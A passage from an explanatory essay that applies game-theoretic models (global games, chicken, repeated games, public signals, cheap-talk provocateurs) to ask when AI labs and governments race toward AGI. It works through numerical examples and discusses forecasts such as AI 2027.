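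Whether the fear reaches everyone depends on how costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the chance that a rival's cost is below c. Consider a side with cost c that expects every rival with a lower cost to race. It expects to lose F(c) × d by holding back, so it will race if that is at least c. The fear spreads all the way if this is true at every cost:

F(c)d ≥ c

Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. In the example, F(c) is c/8, so the left side is 1.25c and the condition always holds. They prove that when it holds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to race, for any μ above zero.

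Risk dominance does not matter in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Suppose two sides both have a cost of 7. If each thought the other equally likely to race or hold back, holding back would yield −5 on average and racing −6.95, so restraint is risk-dominant. In a global game with small errors, each would realise that the other's cost was also about 7. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, each knows only that the other's cost lies between 0 and 8, and both race.

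The result depends on how little the two sides know about each other. AI labs know a good deal about each other, because their heads have given public estimates of the danger and many of their costs, such as the price of computing, are similar. Baliga and Sjöström cite later work by Morris and Shin as suggesting that adding a factor common to both sides would not change their result, as long as enough private variation remained. Rival governments probably come closer to meeting that condition than labs whose leaders discuss their plans in public.

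### Where the fear stops

The spread stops if low-cost rivals are rare enough. If F(c) in the example is instead (c/8)², low costs are much less common. Only one side in 6,400 is then a determined racer, and the spread stops almost immediately, with about one side in 6,200 racing. A side with a cost of 1 is too unlikely to meet a racer for protecting itself to be worthwhile. The spread also stops when both sides are nearly certain of each other's costs and those costs are well above μ. But this only restores the original problem. Everyone racing is still an equilibrium too, because each side would race if it were sure that its rival would.

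It is also enough for one side's motives to be common knowledge. In the original example, suppose everyone knows the second side's cost. If that cost is 0.22 or more, as it is 97% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the second side holds back and the first does too unless it is a determined racer. The second side faces only a 1.25% risk, and the first knows that this is not enough to make the second race. The fear spreads only when each side is unsure of the other. (Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk can restore restraint when determined racers are rare enough.)

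Racing can also stop spreading if losing is bearable enough. If d were 7 instead of 10, sides with costs between 7 and 8 would hold back even if they were certain the other side would race. That value falls outside Baliga and Sjöström's assumptions, but the same calculation applies. The share of sides that race rises from 1.25% and settles at about 9%, which is the only equilibrium. A few sides that would never race therefore have a large effect, because they give cautious sides a reason to expect restraint, as a region of dominant restraint does in a global game.

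Beliefs about the danger of AGI can have the same effect as private costs. Suppose two labs agree on the same payoffs as before, but each knows only its own estimate of the risk and that estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 30%. One third of estimates are below 10%, so one third of labs are determined racers. Fear of them leads other labs to race, raising the share that race to 48%, then 58%, 70%, 90% and finally 100%. If estimates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 50%, 20% of labs are determined racers, and the share that race settles at 26%. When estimates are spread evenly upward from 0, racing stops short of including every lab only if the highest estimates are 36% or more.

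A small change in the range of opinion can therefore make restraint possible or impossible. Whether racing spreads to the most worried labs depends on the number of determined racers and on whether enough labs hold views in between. A lab that puts the risk at 30% has little to fear directly from rivals that put it at 5%, if such rivals are rare. But it will also race if it expects rivals at 12%, 15% and 20% to be frightened into racing.

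Both the deletion argument and the multiplier effect assume that a lab is more likely to race when it expects its rival to, but in some contests that expectation encourages restraint. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two sides that can each try to seize disputed territory. If conflict would do little harm and moving first is a large advantage, each side is more likely to move when it fears that the other will. If conflict would do great harm, a side that expects the other to move is more likely to hold back, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve.

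An AI race could resemble the game of chicken if two racing projects were much more dangerous than one. Suppose a single project carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, but two together carry 25% because they cut corners or sabotage each other. With the usual payoffs, a lab does better to race if its rival holds back (0.50 versus 0), but to hold back if its rival races (−1.40 versus −2.25). One lab would probably race while the other gave way. Fear that a rival will race would then slow a lab down, and the labs most likely to race would be those that expected no resistance.

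### When rivals can watch each other

In both models, players choose once, without seeing what the others do. But frontier AI has only a few leading developers, which release products, hire each other's staff and can change course after seeing what a rival has done. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that being able to respond to rivals can make a large difference. In its model, two firms each develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Further development raises profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Only development at the frontier is dangerous, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

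Suppose stopping is permanent and each firm sees at once when the other stops. At some point, the danger outweighs the extra profit from developing further, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. Either firm can therefore bring about mutual restraint by stopping first, without having to guess what the other will do. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes beyond this point in any equilibrium. Mutual racing might be an equilibrium if the firms had to choose simultaneously, but it cannot last under these conditions.

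If news of a stop arrives late, endless racing can return as an equilibrium. A firm that stops falls behind its rival while the danger continues, and if the rival takes too long to find out, stopping first is not worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, where firms discount the future at 10% a year, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for endless racing to return. AI companies learn about one another's major decisions much faster than that. However, the example assumes that the technology has about a 63% chance of causing disaster in the first year, and that each firm is sure the other is rational.

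They also consider what happens if each firm fears that its rival is a determined racer that will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas imply that every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, firms that are willing to stop may either do so at once or race forever. Above 17%, two such firms become increasingly unlikely to race forever, and at 50% the probability that they do is at most about 4%.

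These firms can tolerate far more doubt than the sides in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, where a 1.25% chance of meeting a determined racer was enough to make everyone race. But if the danger, the gain from further development and the harm from a rival's progress were all a tenth as large, willing firms would need about a 33% chance that the rival was willing to stop, instead of 17%.

Some of this difference comes from how Fudenberg and Koh model the doubt. Their firms are either willing to stop, with payoffs that everyone knows, or never willing to, so there are no intermediate types through which fear could spread. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In that model, states are either greedy or seek only security, and if greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Real labs probably differ by degrees, so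 restraint might be more fragile in a model that combined visible stopping with a full range of motives than it is in *Racing to Ruin*.

The assumption that stopping is permanent is even stronger. A lab that pauses can usually start again, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their upper limit no longer applies if firms can do this. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what that research has made safe. Each firm still sees exactly what the other is doing.

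With one set of numbers from the paper, constant racing is an equilibrium if the effective rate of disaster is at most 1.0, and keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium if it is at least 0.5. Between those levels both outcomes can last, and which one comes about depends on what the firms expect of each other. At a rate of 0.9, for example, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival will never slow down, the leader gives up its advantage for only a brief period of safety. Slowing down then yields 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 from racing throughout.

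Above a rate of 1.0, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The leader's capabilities determine the danger until the rival catches up, so the leader's restraint makes both firms safer until then. Restraint against a racer has no such advantage in the simpler model of an AI race. The advantage depends on the risk coming from the leader alone.

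Past behaviour can also matter when players choose repeatedly. Yildiz describes two models. In the first, conditions drift at random, players can revise their choices frequently, and everyone takes the risk-dominant action. In the second, conditions usually change a little but occasionally change a lot, and each player has a slightly different return from investing. Players can then keep doing what they did before until a large shock leaves only one reasonable choice. If AI development works like the second model, labs that are already racing might continue as evidence of danger gradually accumulates, even if the same evidence would have stopped them from starting. Sudden, unmistakable evidence would be more likely to change their behaviour.

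## When does belief in early AGI make racing rational?

The simple two-choice games above do not include timing. Winning is worth the same whether AGI is two years away or twenty, so a new forecast does not change the players' best choices. Forecasts matter if restraint brings benefits each year it lasts, because the arrival of AGI then limits the total benefit.

### What restraint is worth while it lasts

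Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model two armed groups that live side by side. In each period, each group chooses between peace and a surprise attack. If both choose peace, both earn an income and face the same choice in the next period. The first attack ends peace for good, and each group then gets a fixed payoff that depends on who struck first.

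Their paper does not discuss AI, and the application that follows, including its numbers, is not theirs. Peace stands for mutual restraint, and an attack for breaking away to race. A year of mutual restraint is worth v to each lab, and each year there is a chance h that AGI arrives and ends the game. A lab that breaks away while its rival is still holding back gets a. If both start racing at once, each gets b. A lab whose rival breaks away first gets c, the lowest of the three. Restraint lasts 1/h years on average, so permanent restraint is worth v/h. It is an equilibrium if

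v/h ≥ a

If v = 1, a = 6, b = 2 and c = 0, restraint requires an expected wait of at least 6 years. When both labs expect AGI in 10 years, holding back is worth 10 and breaking away is worth 6, so neither breaks away. If both labs then see a new forecast and expect AGI in 5 years, holding back is worth only 5, so both race even though neither has learned anything about the other.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium under every forecast, because b is greater than c. If the labs expect AGI in 10 years, whether they race therefore depends on what each expects the other to do, as in a bank run. If they expect it in 5 years, each would race even if it fully trusted the other not to, so a shared belief that AGI is near can start a race whatever the labs expect of each other.

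The forecast can start a race even if it is wrong, because the labs act on the h they believe in. In the model, a race never ends once it starts, so it would continue even if everyone went back a few months later to expecting AGI in 10 years. Only one lab has to believe the forecast. If it expects AGI in 5 years, it starts racing, and its rival then races too, whatever the rival thinks of the forecast.

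### How doubt raises the bar

Chassang and Padro i Miquel then turn this into a global game by giving each side a slightly inaccurate private reading of the value of peace. They prove that peace can survive such doubts, however small they are, only if

v/h > a + b − c

In the example, the required wait rises from 6 years to more than 8.

Here, the predatory motive (to race against a rival that holds back) is a − v/h, and the preemptive motive (to race against a rival that races) is b − c. With full knowledge, only the predatory motive matters, because labs in a restraint equilibrium never expect a rival to break away. When labs have private doubts, both motives matter, and restraint holds only if a lab would lose more by breaking away from a restrained rival than it would save by racing against a racing one.

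The second condition is the risk-dominance rule from the previous section, applied to a choice between permanent restraint and a race. It is met when a lab that sees a 50% chance of its rival racing would still hold back. The table extends the example to other odds, on the assumption that if both labs hold back this year, they will continue to do so.

| Expected wait for AGI | Predatory motive | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
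|---|---|---|
| 20 years | −14 | 13% |
| 10 years | −4 | 33% |
| 8 years | −2 | 50% |
| 7 years | −1 | 67% |
| 6 years | 0 | 100% |
| 5 years | +1 | no confidence is enough |

Shortening forecasts from 10 years to 7 would make no difference to two labs with full knowledge. For labs with doubts, it would double the confidence they need in each other, from 33% to 67%. This is because they would gain less from trusting their rivals, though their rivals would be no less trustworthy.

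Labs may also disagree about the date. For unequal players, restraint can survive when the product of what each side would lose by breaking away from a restrained rival is larger than the product of their preemptive motives. In the example, the second product is 2 × 2 = 4. If both labs expect AGI in 7 years, the first product is 1 × 1 = 1, and restraint fails. If one expects it in 7 years and the other in 12, the first product is 1 × 6 = 6, and restraint can survive. The lab with the longer forecast has more to lose from a race, so the other lab has less reason to fear it.

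### What the example holds fixed

The 6-year and 8-year thresholds depend on several simplifications, most importantly that the labs get nothing if AGI arrives while both are holding back. Suppose each would instead get g, perhaps because slower development produced a safer AGI whose benefits both could share. Restraint would then be worth v/h + g. If g is 4, the thresholds fall to 2 and 4 years, and if g is 8, the labs would keep holding back however soon they expected AGI. Short timelines therefore give a lab a reason to race only if it expects to do worse from an AGI developed under mutual restraint than from breaking away.

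The payoffs from a race also stay the same whatever the forecast. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest thinking of such payoffs as sums of yearly amounts, and some of the gain from breaking away could come yearly, for instance as extra sales until AGI arrives. If breaking away were worth 2 immediately plus 0.4 for each year of waiting, it would be worth 6 with a 10-year wait but only 4 with a 5-year wait. Restraint would be worth 5 with a 5-year wait, so with full knowledge it would survive the new forecast. With private doubts it would still fail, because it would need to be worth more than 6.

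Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. If they are right, a is smaller, and labs can tolerate shorter forecasts before racing becomes rational. A belief that the loser would lose everything raises the threshold, but only where there is doubt. If c were −5 instead of 0, the threshold with doubts would rise from 8 years to 13, while the threshold with full knowledge would stay at 6.

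The labs in the example care as much about distant years as about the current one. If they discounted the future by 5% a year, a 10-year wait would be worth only 6.9 years, and restraint would need an expected wait of almost 13 years to survive doubts. Impatience thus has a similar effect to expecting AGI sooner, and fear of AGI may make people impatient. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner in which people who recognise a greater risk of extinction discount the future more heavily and invest less in reducing the risk.

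Finally, the yearly chance of AGI never changes in this model, so the expected wait is as long after ten years without AGI as it was at the start. Many forecasts point to a particular date instead, which makes restraint much harder to sustain. Suppose everyone knew that AGI would arrive in exactly 20 years. With 5 years left, a lab could earn at most 5 by holding back but 6 by breaking away, so both labs would race. A year earlier, a lab that held back would earn 1 and then 2 from the coming race, a total of 3, so it would again do better to break away for 6. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. Abraham and colleagues note that cooperation breaks down in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

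Nobody knows the date that precisely, but it would be enough for everyone to know the year in which the expected wait would fall below 6. A vaguer forecast therefore leaves more room for restraint than a more precise one with the same average.

### Why a shared loss may deter nobody

In Tan's model of a race already under way, a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, so its size does not affect the decision to deploy first. In the "suicide region", each side tries to deploy first even though it expects a loss from doing so, because it expects a larger loss if the other side deploys first.

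This argument has a limit under Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition. If the danger of a race lowers a, b and c by the same amount, the preemptive motive, b − c, does not change, which is Tan's result. But the whole sum, a + b − c, falls because a is lower, so a shared danger can still discourage a lab from breaking away from a restrained rival.

Timelines enter Tan's model through the time available for safety research. The chance that AGI is safe after τ years of research is

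π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the speed at which researchers learn to make it safe. The table uses a λ of 0.2, a catastrophe that costs each side 9 and a deployment cost of 1, with the whole prize going to the leader. These values are illustrations and not Tan's.

| Years of safety research | Chance that AGI is safe | Leading beats following if the prize exceeds | Deploying is worth its risks if the prize exceeds |
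|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 63% | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.0 | 21.3 |

A prize of 5 justifies deployment after ten years of research. After only five years, the same prize lies inside the suicide region, where each side tries to lead because the leader expects to lose about 1.2 and the follower 3.3. Less time for research makes this region much wider. It also raises the region's lower threshold, because an AGI that will probably fail is less worth seizing. For example, a prize of 2 would set off a rush after five years of research but not after two.

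Cooperation between developers can make this worse if its aim is speed. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* extends Tan's model to firms that make deals with each other that increase the value of their AGI projects. These firms deploy sooner, after less safety research, and the expected damage rises unless they have to pay for it.

### Near and distant finish lines

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes the distance to the finish directly in its model of a race for AI supremacy. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Each round brings a benefit of 4, and the winner of the race gets 10,000. The players are a simulated population of 100 who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than reasoning about each other as in the models above.

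If the finish is 100 rounds away, the final prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the ordinary benefit of 4. Unsafe development then takes over unless it leads to disaster more than 78% of the time, although the players would be better off if all were safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. If the finish is a million rounds away, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Safe developers then do better, as long as unsafe ones are likely enough to suffer a disaster or get caught. Han and colleagues obtain similar results when a disaster also harms the other players. Their two cases are extremes, but they show that a near finish has this effect even when players calculate less carefully than those in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model.

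In the repeated version of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, ordinary AI progress also pays something before AGI arrives. Two countries each choose a pace and keep to it. In each round, AGI arrives with chance h. Let G be what a country gains at that point from having accelerated alone: its extra expected prize minus the added danger. Let R be how much more it earns in each earlier round by holding back than by accelerating. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

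G × h/(1 − h) < R

The extra prize in the earlier example was 1.6, so if the added danger reduces the payoff by 1, G is 0.6. If holding back also earns 0.1 more per round, restraint is rational only when the expected wait for AGI is more than 7 rounds. Shortening the forecast from 10 rounds to 5 would therefore end restraint. Abraham and colleagues accordingly conclude that restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

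When the danger is greater than the extra prize, the formula implies the opposite, that a forecast of early AGI gives countries a reason to slow down. If the danger is 3, for example, G is −1.4. Suppose that countries that develop faster can sell better products, so that holding back earns 0.2 less per round. Restraint is then an equilibrium only if the expected wait for AGI is less than 8 rounds. Countries accelerate while AGI is distant because accelerating earns them more each round and the danger is remote.

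Abraham and colleagues also let the countries respond to each other. Both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, a strategy known as grim trigger. If the pace makes no difference to earnings before AGI, their condition for restraint comes down to

added danger > h × extra prize

A country that breaks away has a head start for only one round, because its rival catches on and accelerates too. It profits from the head start only if AGI arrives in that round, but the danger it has created lasts until AGI arrives. Suppose the danger lowers a country's payoff by only 0.2. A single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because the extra prize of 1.6 outweighs the danger. In the repeated game, restraint can last if h is below 12.5%, which means the expected wait for AGI is more than 8 rounds.

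A round here is the time a rival needs to notice a breakaway and respond. Eight rounds last four years if that takes six months, and two years if it takes three. Halving the delay therefore encourages restraint as much as doubling the expected wait for AGI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also accounts for AI firms often having private systems that they have not yet deployed. The longer the gap before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more attractive it is to break away.

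But repeated play doesn't favour restraint in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do preemptive strikes and the prospect that AGI will produce "wonder weapons". Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. Danger has the same effect in the reversed case of the 2025 model.

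### When nearness favours restraint

A forecast of early AGI is often also bad news about safety, since it leaves less time to prepare. In the example based on Chassang and Padro i Miquel, suppose the forecast that cuts the expected wait from 10 years to 5 also convinces both labs that a race is more dangerous, lowering a, b and c by the same amount. Restraint survives if that amount is at least 1 with full knowledge, or more than 3 with doubts. Otherwise, restraint fails because the shorter wait outweighs the greater danger.

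The effect depends on who bears the danger. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find the same for weapons. More weapons discourage attacks by making war worse for everyone, but weapons that mainly hurt the side struck first also make it more urgent to strike. They conclude that nuclear weapons tend to preserve peace, while guns may undermine it. Labs that mainly fear losing control of AGI are in something like the nuclear case, while labs that mainly fear what a victorious rival would do to them are closer to the case of guns. If the danger of early AGI lowers a and b by 1 but c by 5, the wait needed for restraint under doubt rises from 8 years to 11.

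Danger can also grow as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if another year of development would raise profits by about 30% and the yearly risk is 10%, a firm continues even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk passes 30%, the firm prefers to stop, but only if its rival does too. The race can therefore become a coordination game as AGI gets closer, and reassuring each firm that the other will stop could then slow it, even if this would not have worked in the early years.

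A lab that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has a reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 9 units, and a lab puts the chance that its own AGI would be safe at 80% but its rival's at 60%. Deploying first then reduces its expected loss by 1.8 units. If deployment itself involves a loss of 1 unit, the lab should go first even if the prize is worth nothing. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry rather than slow down.

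A large lead also reduces the pressure to race. In Tan's account, a leader with reliable evidence that its rival cannot deploy AGI for a long time can wait until deployment is worth its risks. Short timelines help preserve such a lead because the rival has less time to close the gap. But Tan expects that a laggard who sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe AGI of its own, which he calls a "breakout".

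A leader can also wait too long to use its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a leader that slows down just enough to keep the danger below a ceiling. If the follower is ignored, this reduces the chance that the leader's own project causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the ceiling takes effect late, when capabilities are already very high, and a follower that keeps racing can then catch up.

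A laggard that has no time to catch up may have nothing to gain by trying. In the game where winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, suppose the leader's project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the laggard's pursuit would raise this to 15% by making the leader hurry. The laggard should then race only if it has more than about a 24% chance of winning. It might well have that chance if AGI is ten years away, but may not if AGI is one year away. Roussel and colleagues similarly describe racing as a "suicide mission" for a laggard if it is far enough behind and loss of control would be harmful enough.

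People who are behind do not necessarily give up, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players were drawn to unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, and that high personal risk did not eliminate unsafe development. A forecast of early AGI might therefore lead a lab or state that is behind to take one last gamble when it would do better to drop out.

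### The conditions for a race

Short timelines favour racing most clearly when two labs or states are close enough that either could win, and when one could abandon mutual restraint and succeed before the other responded. Each must also expect a better outcome from racing ahead than from the AGI they would eventually reach under mutual restraint. And expecting AGI soon must not make them so much more afraid of their own projects that the added fear outweighs the appeal of a shorter wait.

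Even then, a forecast can end restraint only if restraint was possible before. Determined racers would race whether they expected AGI in 20 years or in 5, so a new forecast might change how much they spend but not whether they race. For labs that are already racing, short timelines mainly make it harder to stop. Suppose the two labs in the example agreed to stop racing. If they expected AGI in 10 years, the agreement could last if each was at least 33% confident that the other would keep it. If they expected AGI in 5 years, each would break the agreement even if it was certain that the other would keep it.

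## Why can a public forecast or announcement set off a race?

Suppose two labs that expect AGI in 10 years each receive a confidential report that it is only 7 years away. In the example based on Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, each lab now has to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back, up from 33%, to hold back itself. But neither knows that the other has seen the report, so each can assume that its rival still needs only 33%. If a newspaper then prints the report, each lab learns that its rival also needs 67% confidence, and that the rival knows the same about it, even though neither learns anything more about AGI. Labs that would have held back after reading the report in private may therefore race once it is public.

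A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge can come from a public signal, which is information that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. A lab that sees a public forecast of early AGI learns something about the technology and about what its rivals now believe. Its rivals' beliefs can matter to the lab even if it thinks the forecast is wrong, just as depositors may run on a bank because of a newspaper story they know is inaccurate.

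Morris and Shin see signs of this in ordinary markets. Traders seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious, and a briefing moves the market more when hundreds of traders hear it on a conference call than when each hears it separately. Morris and Shin also cite Michael Chwe's 1998 study of Super Bowl advertising, which has an exceptionally high price per viewer. Chwe found that the firms paying extra for large audiences sell products that people want more if others buy them too, such as Macintosh computers and beer, rather than products like batteries.

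### How much publicity adds

Morris and Shin measure the effect of publicity in their investment example. Applied to two labs, holding back yields θ if the other lab holds back too and θ − 1 if it races, while racing yields 0. Everyone sees a public estimate y of θ, with a typical error (standard deviation) of τ. Each lab also has a private reading with a typical error of σ. It combines the two, giving more weight to the more accurate one, and holds back if the result is above a cutoff κ. In equilibrium,

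κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y))

where

γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The right-hand side of the first equation is the probability that a lab exactly at the cutoff assigns to its rival racing. There is only one cutoff if γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28. If γ is larger, some values of y give several cutoffs, and the race can again be self-fulfilling.

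The table gives an illustration, with numbers that are not Morris and Shin's. The private error is 0.10 throughout.

| Error of the public estimate | γ | Cutoff if the public estimate is 0.5 | Cutoff if the public estimate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 11.7 | 0.07, 0.50 or 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the first row, if the public estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a lab that would have held back with a private reading of 0.50 now needs a reading of 0.81 to do so. If its rival's behaviour did not change, 0.525 would be enough. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from how the lab expects its rival to react to the news. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the full effect to the effect of the information alone the publicity multiplier, which is about 13 in this case. The multiplier is largest when γ is just below 2π, and very small when private readings are much more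 accurate than the public estimate.

In the second row, the public estimate is a little more accurate, and two labs that both put θ at 0.5 might hold back or race, depending on which cutoff they expect each other to use. Both outcomes are possible only while the public estimate is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If it falls to 0.4, only the highest cutoff is left, and nearly every lab races. Bad public news can thus rule out the outcome in which both labs hold back.

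The public estimate in the second row is still less accurate than each lab's own reading. Making both more accurate can have the same effect, because γ depends on the fourth power of τ but only about the square of σ. Halving both errors in the first row would raise γ from 3.5 to 13.9.

It is hard to know which side of the line AI labs fall on. A lab sees its own unreleased models, so its private estimate may be much better than any public forecast, which would keep γ low. But it knows less about its rivals' models, and governments know less still. It also matters how accurate the actors think the public forecast is. A forecast with a single year in its title may seem more precise than it was meant to be.

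### Forecasts and reports since 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the American government would end up running the project to build it. The essays reached many people outside the field, and critics accused Aschenbrenner of contributing to an arms race. Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the timing does not show that the commission took the idea from him.

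The commission's recommendation was a different kind of signal because it concerned American intentions more than the technology. A Chinese official who thought AGI was decades away could still conclude from it that the United States might be determined to race. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, that belief alone can frighten cautious actors into racing. But the commission only advises Congress, so a careful reader would have given its recommendation less weight. Researchers have since quoted the recommendation as an example of competitive American rhetoric. Showing that it sped up a Chinese project would require evidence of how Chinese decision-makers interpreted it.

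A lab can reveal its own expectations more directly than any outside forecaster. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with official timelines, and expresses doubt about the prediction. A rival that shared those doubts would still have learned what Anthropic believed, or at least what it wanted the government to believe.

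*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published the following month, has the best-documented audience. It describes year by year how superhuman AI might arrive, with one ending in which the leading American company races and another in which it slows down. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported in a round-up of reactions that almost a million people had visited the website within weeks. Project members had also given a talk at OpenAI by then.

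Vice President JD Vance also read it. When the journalist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know and worried that China might not pause too. One LessWrong reader thought the scenario had failed, since Vance still saw a pause as something that might harm America in an arms race. Another thought it remarkable that a vice president would treat a pause as conceivable. Vance's answer fits a coordination game, but it does not show that reading the scenario changed his willingness to race.

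Benchmark results are public signals too, and forecasters respond to them. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Showing that benchmarks make labs race is much harder, because a lab usually knows its own model's scores before anyone else does, and because a better model also attracts customers, which gives every lab a commercial reason to spend more.

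Another METR study prompted a larger change that autumn. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

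Two days later, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) whose title means roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", reported both the forecast and METR's numbers. American and Chinese labs could therefore each assume that the other side had seen them. The article also noted that METR had concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but had left the supporting details out of the public version of its report, so Anthropic's rivals learned the conclusion without being able to check it.

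No lab or government is known to have sped up because of the November forecast. Even if one had sped up after the forecast, the forecast might not have been the cause, since faster AI progress would both shorten forecasts and give labs new reasons to spend. The evidence would be clearer if a lab or government learned nothing new about AI but changed its plans after discovering that its rivals had seen the forecast.

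### Signals sent by acting

Labs also reveal their beliefs through their investments. Data centres for AGI are expensive, and building them would be a mistake for a company that did not expect to use them, so large investments are harder to fake than statements. But a rival cannot easily tell what an investment means, because the same data centres would suit a lab that expected AGI in two years and one that expected only to sell more chatbots. A rival that fears the lab expects AGI soon can mistake ordinary commercial growth for the start of a race.

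A government may reveal its fears by trying to prevent a race. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) analyses a similar problem, in which a central bank defends a fixed exchange rate. The bank gives up if the share of speculators attacking the currency exceeds θ. Only the bank knows θ exactly, and each speculator has a private estimate of it. Suppose attacking costs 40% of what a successful attack brings in. If the bank can do nothing to deter an attack, there is only one equilibrium, in which it gives up whenever θ is below 0.6.

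Now suppose the bank can first make attacks more expensive, for instance by raising interest rates, at a cost to itself. A very weak bank would not bear that cost to defend a currency it expected to lose, and a very strong one would not need to, so raising rates reveals that the bank is somewhere in between. If speculators would ignore the rise, the bank does best to do nothing, and the currency still falls whenever the bank's strength is below 0.6. If they would back off once rates reached a certain level, the bank raises them to that level when its strength is in the middle range. The currency might then fall only when the bank's strength is below 0.5, or 0.3, or 0.1, depending on the level of rates at which speculators would back off. Angeletos and colleagues call this a "policy trap", because the best policy depends on how the speculators expect each other to react to it.

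A government that wanted AI labs to hold back could be in the same position as the bank. If it suddenly announced penalties for fast development, labs might take them as proof that it would enforce restraint, or they might conclude that officials had seen evidence of an imminent race. The comparison is loose, since the model has many small speculators and AI has a few large labs. But it shows why a measure that makes racing more expensive may fail to slow a race if everyone reads it as a sign of panic.

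### Third parties who want a race

Some public messages come from people who would gain if others raced. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add such a person to their arms race model and call him a provocateur. He knows how costly racing is for side A, and everyone knows he wants A to race and side B to hold back. He can only talk in public. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and bind no one.

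The provocateur can influence side A by sending a public message that frightens side B. He can't tell A anything about itself, because A already knows its own costs, but A has to take B's fear into account. He speaks up only when A is a cautious side that would race if it expected B to. B knows this, so when it hears the message, it expects A to race and races too, unless it is a side that would never race. A then races because it expects B to. The provocation is self-fulfilling, since A would have held back if he had kept quiet and B had read nothing into his silence.

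This example, whose numbers are not Baliga and Sjöström's, shows the size of the effect. A side loses 10 if it holds back while the other races, and gains 1 if it races while the other holds back. Each side also loses some amount by racing, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20.

| Situation | Chance that A races | Chance that B races |
|---|---|---|
| No provocateur exists | 9% | 9% |
| The provocateur speaks (18% of cases) | 100% | 50% |
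| The provocateur stays silent (82% of cases) | 12% | 10% |

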